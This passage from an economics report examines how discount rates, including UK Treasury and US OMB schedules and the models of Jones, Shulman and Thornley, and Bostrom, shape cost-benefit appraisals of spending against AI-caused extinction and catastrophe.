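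0.95 × 1/52 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.12

pounds today. About 85% of this comes from the poor future. If the catastrophe killed everyone instead of impoverishing them, the second term would be zero and the pound would be worth less than 2p. A disaster with survivors therefore lowers the discount rate on money, while extinction raises it. An allowance for "catastrophic risk" that combines the two can't be right for both.

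Freeman and Groom lower the discount rate by 0.5 percentage points because rare economic disasters make safe savings more valuable. They also propose a special rate for projects that bring the largest benefits when society is doing badly, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. They call these social insurance projects. An ordinary project would carry a risk premium of 1.0%, because its benefits tend to arrive when people are already prosperous. A social insurance project would carry a premium of −0.5%, giving it a rate of 1.5% for the first thirty years. A benefit of £1 billion in year 125 would be worth £45 million today from an ordinary project and £281 million, about six times as much, from a social insurance project.

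Emergency food stocks and backup controls for the electricity grid, built in case an AI system disables the normal ones, would fit the description well. Under the proposal, a department would still have to persuade HM Treasury to grant the exception, and it would have to treat deaths consistently. If incomes halve, people can afford to pay less for safety, so with η at 1 the money value of a life falls from £2 million to £1 million. Each of those pounds counts double, so the death again has the same weight as one today. An appraiser who used the special rate but kept the value at £2 million would give each death twice that weight because the victims were poorer.

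### Uncertain growth and declining rates

Nobody knows how rich people will be in 200 years, and that uncertainty lowers the discount rate on money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether consumption doubles or halves. With η at 1, a future pound is worth 50p in today's terms if consumption doubles and £2 if it halves, an average of £1.25. An appraiser who used only average consumption, 1.25 times today's level, would value the pound at 80p. Economists attribute the difference to a precautionary motive, meaning that people save more when they might turn out poor.

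If growth only varied from year to year around a known average, the discount rate would be lower by the same amount at every date. The economist Christian Gollier showed that the rate is lower for more distant dates when good and bad times persist, or when people don't know the long-run average. In the next table, growth will be either 2% or 0.5% a year forever, with equal probability. Again, η is 1 and ρ is zero.

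| Years from now | Present value of £1 | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99p | 1.24% |
| 30 | 71p | 1.16% |
| 100 | 37p | 0.99% |
| 200 | 19p | 0.82% |
| 500 | 4p | 0.64% |

Discounting at the average growth rate of 1.25% would value the pound in year 200 at only 8p. Most of the pound's value comes from the future in which growth has been slow, because people are poorer in that future and an extra pound benefits them more.

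The arithmetic is the same as for an unknown hazard. Weitzman applied it to an unknown return on capital, which caused a long dispute. Suppose a government can invest £1 for 200 years, and the yearly return will be either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. Weitzman averaged the two present values of £1 received in year 200, which gives 6.8p. A project costing £1 would then have to pay at least £14.63 in year 200. Gollier pointed out that one could just as well average the future values of the £1 investment. These are about £7 and £17,293, so the project would have to pay at least their average, £8,650. The first method gives a discount rate of 1.35% and the second gives 4.64%. Over longer periods, the first rate falls towards 1% and the second rises towards 5%.

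Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010. The second method leaves out how rich the recipients will be. If returns are high for two centuries, people will be much richer, and the £17,293 will do them little good. In the simplest case, where η is 1 and consumption grows at the same rate as capital, the £1 investment produces the same welfare whichever return occurs. The required payment is then £14.63, as Weitzman calculated. Gollier and Weitzman concluded that the long-run rate should decline towards its lowest possible value.

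How far the discount rate should decline is an empirical question. Freeman and Groom found that the UK's declining schedule rested on old models fitted to American interest rates, and they recalculated it from British consumption between 1830 and 2025. Ordinary fluctuations over those two centuries were too small and brief to produce much decline. Only the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth produced a substantial one. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With such shifts included, the rate for each further year of delay falls by about 0.75 percentage points over the first 100 years and hardly at all after that.

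This argument is about money, so it gives no reason to discount lives at a declining rate. HM Treasury's health rate contains no growth term, so uncertainty about incomes can't justify its fall from 1.5% to 1.071% after year 75, though uncertainty about the hazard could.

### Very fast growth

Advanced AI might also quickly make people much richer. Suppose consumption grows by 30% a year for twenty years. It would then be 190 times its present level. With η at 1, a pound in year 20 would do as much good as half a penny today, and with η at 1.25, as much as about a seventh of a penny. Almost no ordinary investment whose benefits arrive after such a boom would be worth making now.

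A possible boom has much less effect than a certain one. If there is a 10% chance of the boom and a 90% chance of steady 2% growth, a pound in year 20 is worth 61p, compared with 67p if 2% growth were certain. The boom can remove at most 10% of the value because it has only a 10% chance of happening. Averaging the two growth rates before discounting would be a serious mistake, because it would give growth of 4.8% a year and value the pound at 39p.

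Government bond yields are a rough check on how likely investors think the boom is. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 British government bonds with terms of ten to forty years paid between 1.7% and 2.2% a year after inflation. If investors were confident of growth near 30%, they would have little reason to lend at 2%, since they would expect to be far richer by the time of repayment. But these yields can't rule out a small probability of very fast growth, because such a probability barely changes the value of a later pound.

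Fast growth doesn't make later deaths less important. If η is 1, someone 190 times as rich would pay about 190 times as much to stay alive, which cancels the fall in the value of a pound to them. In appraisals of AI safety measures, fast growth mainly lowers the value of protecting property.

The distribution of the gains also matters. Suppose AI raises average consumption tenfold, but nearly all of the increase goes to the owners of the systems and most people's consumption halves. An appraiser using the average and an η of 1 would count a pound lost by a typical household as 10p, when it should count as £2. Freeman and Groom ask HM Treasury to consider carefully whether average or median consumption is the right reference point. With their η of 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income.

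### Investing the money instead

Samida and Weisbach defend discounting money at the market return by appealing to the Pareto principle, which also rules out discounting welfare. Suppose a government can spend £1 million on a project that will give people in 2226 goods worth £100 million. It could instead invest the £1 million at 3% a year after inflation and leave the proceeds to the same people.

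| What the government does | People now | People in 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the project | Lose £1 million | Gain £100 million |
| Invests the money and hands it over | Lose £1 million | Gain £369 million |
| Lets people now keep the money | No change | No change |

The investment leaves people in 2226 £269 million better off than the project does, and nobody is worse off. An appraiser who chose the project because later people matter equally would therefore leave those people worse off than they could have been. Discounting at 3% avoids this mistake, because it values the £100 million at only £271,000 and so rejects the project. The theorem allows money to be discounted in this way because it ranks lifetime utilities, not money. Samida and Weisbach also distinguish how much we should leave to future people from the form in which we should leave it. If we owe later people more,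 we should save more and put the savings where they earn the most.

The argument works when the investment is a real alternative. Over 200 years, that requires a good deal.

#### Which return, and for how long?

Market returns differ between investments. Freeman and Groom put the safe return in the UK at about 2%, the extra return on shares at about 5%, and the return a government would require on an average public project, based on market evidence, at about 3.9%. In 200 years, £1 million would grow to £52 million at 2%, £2.1 billion at 3.9% and £753 billion at 7%, the total return on shares. The appropriate rate depends on whether the project pays off in good times or bad. Shares earn a high return partly because they lose value in bad times, which is when a measure against catastrophe is most useful. Such a measure should be compared with an investment that also pays out in a disaster,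 and investors accept a return below the safe rate for that protection.

The fund must also survive. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government spends it, or that war or fraud destroys it, the expected value of the £369 million falls to about £49 million, and the £100 million project becomes the better choice. The longest bond yield that Freeman and Groom list is for forty years, and a fund that runs longer than that depends on future governments and on trustees not yet born.

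The size of the fund also limits the argument. A fund that earned 3.5% a year and reinvested everything, in an economy growing at 2%, would increase its share of the economy about 18-fold in 200 years. If it began with 5.4% of all capital, at that rate it would own all capital by 2226, but its return would fall long before then. The argument therefore suits a £1 million project much better than compensation for a global disaster.

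#### Does anyone pay it out?

Cost-benefit analysis usually requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. If the government rejects the project and people today spend the money on themselves, people in 2226 receive nothing. The relevant comparison is then between the first and third rows of the table. The Pareto criterion doesn't rank them, because people today do better in one and people in 2226 do better in the other.

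The appraiser has to weigh the gains and losses by their effect on welfare. With ρ at zero, η at 1 and growth of 2%, the £100 million in 2226 counts as £1.9 million today, so the project is worth its £1 million cost. An appraiser who discounted at the market return would have rejected it in favour of a fund that nobody intended to create. Samida and Weisbach can reply that the mistake is the failure to save, but an official who controls one safety budget and not national saving has to choose among the options that exist.

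#### Can money compensate the dead?

The argument is harder to make for deaths. At 3.5%, a fund of £2,055 grows to £2 million in 200 years, and discounting at that rate treats the £2 million as adequate compensation for a life. The victim can't spend that money, though, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to pay. The fund could pay people before the catastrophe, as employers pay more for dangerous work, but those workers accept only a small extra risk and expect to live to enjoy the money.

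A fund might still be useful if it could prevent the deaths. If a safeguard in 2225 would save lives at £2 million each, £2,055 set aside now could save one of them, and a government could reasonably wait. But the cost of saving a life is likely to rise with incomes. If it rises by 2% a year, saving one life in 200 years will cost £105 million, and the government must set aside about £108,000 for it today. And if engineers can make the AI system safe only while they are building it, money spent in 2225 will not prevent the deaths.

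Health differs from money in the same way. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the health economist Hayden Holmes notes that people can't trade, save or bank it. He adds that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later in life, the opposite of what we would expect if they were impatient. Market returns show how people exchange money over time, but little about how to compare one person's death with another's.

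Freeman and Groom say that real options methods are needed for extinction and lock-in (a change that nobody can later undo). These methods value the chance to learn something before taking an irreversible step. Suppose a new AI system will bring benefits of £10 billion if it is safe and permanent losses of £100 billion if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of £4.5 billion, so it would pass a simple appraisal. If a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, the government could wait and release it only if it is. At a 3% discount rate, waiting is worth £9.2 billion before the cost of the tests. Waiting is better because the government learns whether the system is safe before releasing it, and changing the discount rate can't reproduce that benefit.

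### The British rates

Before 2003, the UK government based its discount rate on what money would have earned in the private sector. It then switched to the Ramsey rule, which gave a rate of 3.5%, and kept that rate until 2026. Freeman and Groom reached 3% from different inputs.

| Part of the rate | HM Treasury, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
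| Growth (ηg) | 1.0 × 2.0% = 2.0% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Catastrophic risk, or risk premium | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Adjustment to match other evidence | None | 0.125% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Freeman and Groom keep the 1.0% but reinterpret it as a premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. They object that the old allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts, and they move obsolescence into the estimate of each project's benefits. Their 3% includes no allowance for the chance that people will no longer exist, so anyone who adopts it has to multiply later benefits by a separate probability of survival. The old rate appeared to make this step unnecessary.

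The evidence for keeping ρ at 0.5% is thin. Freeman and Groom say that some views of welfare require ρ to be zero, that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce, and that they relied on the best available evidence and expert opinion. No argument specific to deaths or to distant generations supports the figure.

Both schedules fall with time.

| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
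|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, standard | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| HM Treasury, health and life | 1.5% | 1.286% | 1.071% |
| HM Treasury, without ρ | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.14% |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited present values to 125 years. A standard British appraisal would therefore give no weight to the 10 million deaths 200 years from now, which discounts them more heavily than any rate in the table. They could appear only in an additional test, which the February guidance told officials to carry out for proposals lasting more than fifty years by repeating the calculation without pure time preference and explaining the difference. The guidance attributed this to the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a policy irreversibly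 transfers significant wealth from the future to the present. The rates for this test continue beyond year 125, falling from 1.71% to 0.86% after year 300. In year 200 the discount factor is 0.0127, so the 10 million deaths would count as 127,000. That is still too low for deaths, because the test keeps the growth term.

Freeman and Groom would abolish the test. They want a single discount rate for each level of risk and length of time, with a table of undiscounted effects alongside it so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years they recommend an explicit analysis of welfare, because small errors in the rate compound. An error of half a percentage point changes the present value of an effect in year 200 by a factor of about 2.7. For measures against AI catastrophe, this would improve on the 125-year limit, as long as officials carry out the analysis and don't ignore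 effects after the schedule ends.

HM Treasury published its response to the review and updated its discounting guidance on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, including the 3% headline rate and a reassessment of the rate every five years. Anyone using the February figures for health and for later years, or the review's proposed replacements, should first check them against the October guidance.

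### The American rates

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rates in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version requires two calculations, one at 3% and one at 7%. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data, describes these as the rates for consumption and investment. In 2023, OMB replaced both with a single rate of 2%. According to the National Law Review, this rate applied to effects up to 2079 and then fell gradually, to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

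According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the 2023 version of Circular A-4 in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Two months later, OMB's director revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, the companion circular on federal spending programmes, and restored the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

The 10 million deaths 200 years from now count as 190,000 deaths today at a flat 2% rate, 27,000 at 3% and 13 at 7%. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a regulation affects later generations, but the main results use 3% and 7%.

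These rates come from observed returns, which are compatible with many values of ρ, so an American official who wanted to follow the theorem could not simply subtract ρ from them. The official would have to calculate a new rate from estimates of growth and survival, leaving out growth when discounting deaths.

### Removing pure time preference

The British rate and the rates of Stern and Nordhaus do come with a breakdown of their parts. In the next table, the rate on money includes growth and risk, while the rate on welfare includes only the allowance for catastrophe or extinction. The last column shows the 10 million deaths discounted at the rate on welfare.

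| Source | Full rate on money | Pure time preference | Money without it | Welfare without it | 10 million deaths in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, February 2026 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.37 million |
| Freeman and Groom | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 10 million |
| Stern | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 8.19 million |
| Nordhaus | About 5% | 1.5% | About 3.5% | 0% | 10 million |

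The two figures of 10 million still need multiplying by the chance that humanity survives until 2226, because neither rate includes it.

At the old British rate of 3.5%, the deaths count as about 10,300. Removing pure time preference raises this 2.6 times, to 27,000. Removing growth as well raises it about fiftyfold, to 1.37 million. Replacing the 1.0% for catastrophic risk with Stern's 0.1% for extinction then raises it sixfold, to 8.19 million. The theorem against discounting by date justifies only the first change, which is the smallest. An official who accepted the theorem but still discounted deaths at 3.0% would leave the larger errors uncorrected.

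The thousandfold gap between Stern and Nordhaus also nearly disappears for deaths when the discount rate excludes pure time preference and growth. The rest of the gap comes only from Stern's allowance for extinction. Nordhaus could object that he chose ρ and η together to match market returns, so lowering one means raising the other. A higher η would keep his discount rate on money at 5%, but it would not change the weight of a death.

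Stern and Nordhaus would still disagree about losses of property. Preventing £1 billion of damage in 2226 is worth £62 million today at Stern's 1.4%, but only £58,000 at Nordhaus's 5%.

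## Cost-benefit models of AI catastrophe and safety spending

Economists and philosophers who have modelled AI catastrophe use yearly discount rates from zero to 7%. Those who ask how much to spend on safety mostly conclude that governments should spend far more, even at the higher rates. Their conclusion holds at those rates because they mainly count people who are alive now or will be when the catastrophe comes. The discount rate matters much more when they also count later generations.

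### Extinction in year 10

Suppose that AI has some chance of causing human extinction ten years from now, and that a measure available today would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. If people survive, there will always be 8 billion of them, with the same level of welfare as today, and the critical level is zero. Discounting continuously at a yearly rate r over an unlimited future, the expected gain in years of life is

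0.001 × 8 billion × e^(−10r) / r

The factor e^(−10r) discounts for the ten years until the event, and 1/r is the sum of all the discounted years after it. The gain is about 0.16 billion person-years at a discount rate of 3.5%, 0.72 billion at 1% and 7.9 billion at 0.1%.

Counting only people now alive gives a different answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts their average remaining life at about 40 years. If remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between zero and 80 years, people now alive would live an average of about 31 years after year 10.

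| Yearly rate | Gain to everyone, now and later (billion person-years) | Gain to people now alive (billion person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.161 | 0.088 |
| 1% | 0.724 | 0.178 |
| 0.1% | 7.92 | 0.237 |
| 0% | No limit | 0.245 |

The gain to everyone is 49 times as large at a discount rate of 0.1% as at 3.5%, even though the event is only ten years away. The delay accounts for a factor of only 1.4. The remaining factor of 35 comes from the length of the lost future, since most of the years lost to extinction come long after the event.

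Of these rates, Stern's 0.1% for extinction is the easiest to defend. The 3.5% rate includes growth, which doesn't apply because welfare stays constant, and pure time preference, which the theorem excludes. A 1% rate is acceptable only as an estimate of the hazard from causes the measure doesn't address, and it looks too high for that. If an appraiser thinks hazards of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the expected gain is the average of the two results, 4.3 billion person-years, the same as under a constant hazard of 0.18%. An official required to add 0.5% for pure time preference to Stern's hazard would get 1.3 billion person-years.

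Government discount rates give much smaller figures. The gain is 0.057 billion person-years at the American rate of 7% and 0.20 billion at 3%. HM Treasury's February rates for health, with nothing counted after year 125, give about 0.40 billion. Discounted at 7%, the loss of all future human life is less than a quarter of the undiscounted loss to people now alive.

### The ordinary case for spending

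Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method that US agencies use for transport and environmental rules. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and expect the package to lower its probability during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They then calculate the benefit to Americans alone:

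1. With a world population below 9 billion, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
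4. Discounting for ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion.

Even a discount rate of 7% only halves the benefit, because Shulman and Thornley value each victim's remaining life at the date of death and discount that value only for the years until then. They leave out everyone who would have been born after the catastrophe. About 80% of the American life-years saved belong to people alive in 2025, and the $517 billion benefit to them alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

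The margin is smaller if the appraiser values years of life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 a year, the benefit discounted at 7% is about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, the benefit is $405 billion without discounting, $301 billion at 3% and $206 billion at 7%. With this threshold and the cautious estimate of 0.1 percentage points, the package passes without discounting but fails at 3% and 7%.

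Most of the money is for biological defences, but Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety research and governance. At $7 million a life and a discount rate of 7%, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Without discounting, a reduction of 1 in 127,000 would be enough. An official could accept either figure and still ask for evidence that the research would reduce the risk by that much.

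That evidence is the weakest part of the case. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know in 2025, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim seem modest without testing it. Epidemiologists understand how a vaccine for a known family of viruses works, but nobody can yet say how much a year of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, lowers the chance of a disaster.

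Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on the value of future generations. They think a government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They also claim that governments would reduce existential risk by almost as much if they funded everything that passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. Whether that is true depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish.

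### How large a share of GDP

The economist Charles Jones (2025) begins his model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of its people. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

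In the model, society has an income y and spends x of it on safety for one period of ten years. At the end of the period, everyone dies with a probability p(x), which falls as spending rises. Society chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

Here u is the utility of consumption during the period, V is the utility of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts V by 1% a year for ten years. At the best level of spending, the utility lost by giving up another pound of consumption equals the fall in risk from spending that pound, multiplied by the discounted value of remaining life.

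Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% without any spending, that half of this risk is unavoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He sets η to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and 23.2% if it is 2%.

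The next table gives solutions to Jones's equation for other discount rates. The rows that include later generations use a constant population and a value for each year of life of 4.5 times present annual consumption per person, which follows from valuing 40 years of life at $10 million.

| Who counts | Yearly discount rate | Best spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 7% | 9.6% | 0.76% |
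| People now alive | 3.5% | 13.2% | 0.70% |
| People now alive (Jones's own case) | 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| People now alive | 0% | 16.9% | 0.65% |
| Later generations too | 1% | 28.5% | 0.57% |
| Later generations too | 0.1% | 52% | 0.51% |

If only people now alive are counted, lowering the discount rate from 7% to zero raises the best level of spending by less than a factor of two. As in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the rate applies only to the years before the catastrophe, because the $10 million value of a life already reflects how people value the rest of their own lives.

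Giving later generations a weight of 0.1% justifies spending about half of GDP on safety, which is the kind of demand that Shulman and Thornley fear. The additional money reduces the risk only slightly, because half of the risk is unavoidable and lower spending already removes most of the other half. This fits their claim that the spending justified by ordinary cost-benefit analysis achieves most of the available safety.

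But the result changes if safety spending is less effective. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk, Jones finds that people who care only about themselves should spend 7.2% of GDP, which leaves a risk of 0.93%. With later generations included at 0.1%, the best share is 69%, and the risk falls to 0.61%. A policy that ignored later generations would therefore miss most of the achievable reduction. Shulman and Thornley's claim is most secure when a little spending removes much of the avoidable risk.

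Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The extinction risk varied between 0% and 2%, the avoidable share of that risk between none and all of it, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations, where the risk was low and the measures were ineffective, it was best to spend nothing. When he gave weight to one future generation the size of the present one, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 15%. The version published as a book chapter in 2025 keeps his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even with no weight on future generations.

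### Does a higher risk weaken the incentive?

Jones finds that a greater danger justifies more spending. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to prevent it.

The model distinguishes each person's yearly risk of individual death from the yearly risk of extinction, h. A purely selfish person discounts for both, so if the risk of individual death is 2.5% and h is 0.1%, their discount rate is about 2.6% a year. Someone who cares equally about their descendants discounts less, because births replace deaths. If the population is constant, they discount only for extinction, at 0.1% a year.

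If people raise their estimate of h to 1%, the selfish person's rate rises by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%. The rate of the person who cares about descendants rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, because having children can preserve a family line after a parent's death, but not if everybody dies. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the risk could be counterproductive, because it makes people less patient and therefore less willing to invest in safety.

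A higher annual hazard, h, lowers the value of investments that don't change the risk. The benefits of a flood defence that pays off in thirty years have a weight of 97% if h is 0.1%, but only 74% if h is 1%. Discovering an unavoidable danger also lowers the value of a measure against a different one. In the year-10 example, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% reduces the gain from 7.9 billion person-years to 0.72 billion.

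That conclusion doesn't follow when people discover a danger that the measure would reduce. In Jones's model, doubling that risk leaves more for spending to remove, so the best share of GDP to spend on safety rises. Growiec and Prettner accept that a measure people believe will work is an exception, since approving it lets people lower their estimate of h again. That exception covers most of the relevant proposals, including AI safety research and a pause in developing dangerous systems, both of which Growiec and Prettner mention.

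The effect on impatience is probably small as well. Growiec and Prettner cite experimental evidence that adults discount their own future at about 33% a year on average. At that rate, an extra percentage point for extinction would hardly change their behaviour. The paper doesn't estimate AI risk, so it explains a possible mechanism without showing that this mechanism accounts for low spending.

### Trading survival for growth

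AI might also make people richer or help them live longer, so an appraiser may have to weigh a risk of extinction against large benefits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on η, because a high η means that people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

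The following figures illustrate this reasoning and are not Jones's own. In this example, everyone has 40 years left to live, a year of life is worth 4.5 years of present consumption, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without the new AI. The table gives the highest immediate risk of death that these people should accept.

| What success brings | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year, η = 1 | 25% | 21% |
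| Growth of 10% a year, η = 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 40 more years of life, with consumption constant | 50% | 23% |

η affects the acceptable risk far more than the discount rate does when the benefit is growth. If the benefit is longer life, η has no effect in this example, but discounting cuts the acceptable risk by more than half because all the additional years are at least 40 years away.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much consumption would grow without the new AI. If it would not grow at all, the acceptable risk for η = 2 rises from 8% to 14%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds growth from other sources and the option of pausing to work on safety to Jones's model, and finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

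Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological progress would still be risky, because some dangerous technologies already exist. All of the calculations above leave out this risk. Faster progress may raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for a while, but it shortens the time that humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes societies richer sooner, and Aschenbrenner expects richer societies to spend more on safety. In the December 2025 version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster development increases both consumption and safety, so one can choose it without setting a discount rate.

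2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's distinction between state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and transition risk, which comes from the experiments that lead to new technology. If existing weapons carry a hazard of 0.1% a year and humanity needs 100 years to develop a defence, the total state risk is 9.5%. Doubling the speed of progress would cut the wait to 50 years and the risk to 4.9%. Running the same experiments earlier leaves the total transition risk unchanged, unless rushing makes each experiment more dangerous. If the yearly transition hazard rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard for half the time, so the total risk roughly doubles.

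Many people fear rushed AI development, so the general argument for growth doesn't settle whether AI companies should go faster. Where faster progress raises risk now and lowers it later, the discount rate alone can determine whether it is worthwhile. Suppose acceleration raises the chance of extinction in year 5 by 1 percentage point and lowers it in year 50 by 1.5 points. If all generations count, acceleration is worthwhile only at discount rates below about 0.9% a year. For people now alive, it is harmful even without discounting, because few of them will have many years left by year 50.

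### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom counts only people now alive and reaches a very different conclusion about haste. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

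The 97% limit assumes no discounting. With a pure time preference (ρ) of 1.5% a year, the same formula gives a limit of about 61%, and at 3% it gives 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Using ρ this way is consistent with the theorem if ρ describes how people weigh the years within their own lives and the weights depend on age rather than on the calendar date.

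Bostrom then asks how long to delay the launch if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 170,000 people die of other causes each day in the meantime. The table gives his results for an initial risk of 50%. Safety progress of 10% a year means each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Safety progress | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3% a year |
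|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% a year | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

In this model, discounting favours caution because it shrinks the value of the distant reward but barely changes the weight given to dying soon. The discount rate matters most when the risk is high and safety progress is slow. With an initial risk of 5% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching immediately is best with or without discounting.

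A higher discount rate can also favour an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want the improvement sooner. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, life would be twice as good after the launch, and medicine has already cut death rates before it. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is 1.3 years at a discount rate of 3% and 5.1 years at 1.5%.

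He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In seven of his eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20%, the best policy is a pause of 3.6 months to 1.3 years before full deployment. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Much of the disagreement is about whose interests to count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In the year-10 example, the population is fixed at 8 billion. If people now alive lived for 1,400 years, they would replace others who would otherwise have been born, and the total years lived would not change. A delay would then lose no person-years, and any reduction in extinction risk would justify waiting, unless superintelligence also improved people's lives or protected them from other dangers. An appraiser who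 includes later generations should therefore not rely on Bostrom's delays, whatever the discount rate.

### Estimates of probability and timing

The probabilities in these models come from surveys and individual judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was above 10%. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% before 2070. They also cite a 2022 survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control.

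Estimates of timing vary just as much. The estimate from the 2022 survey was a 50% chance by 2059 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan and outperform people in important fields would be feasible by 2070, while Ord gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2120. These estimates all predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and Shulman and Thornley say that progress had already exceeded almost all expectations when they wrote. They also warn that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

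An appraisal needs the timing of a catastrophe as well as its probability. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10% comes to about 1% per decade, which matches Jones's main assumption. If most of the 10% fell in the next ten years, the case for spending now would be far stronger. Timing matters most to someone who counts only people now alive. For them, moving the extinction in the example from year 10 to year 60 reduces the undiscounted loss from 0.245 billion person-years to 0.020 billion, because most people now alive would have died by then. For someone who also counts future people and discounts at 0.1% a year, the same delay reduces the loss by only 5%.

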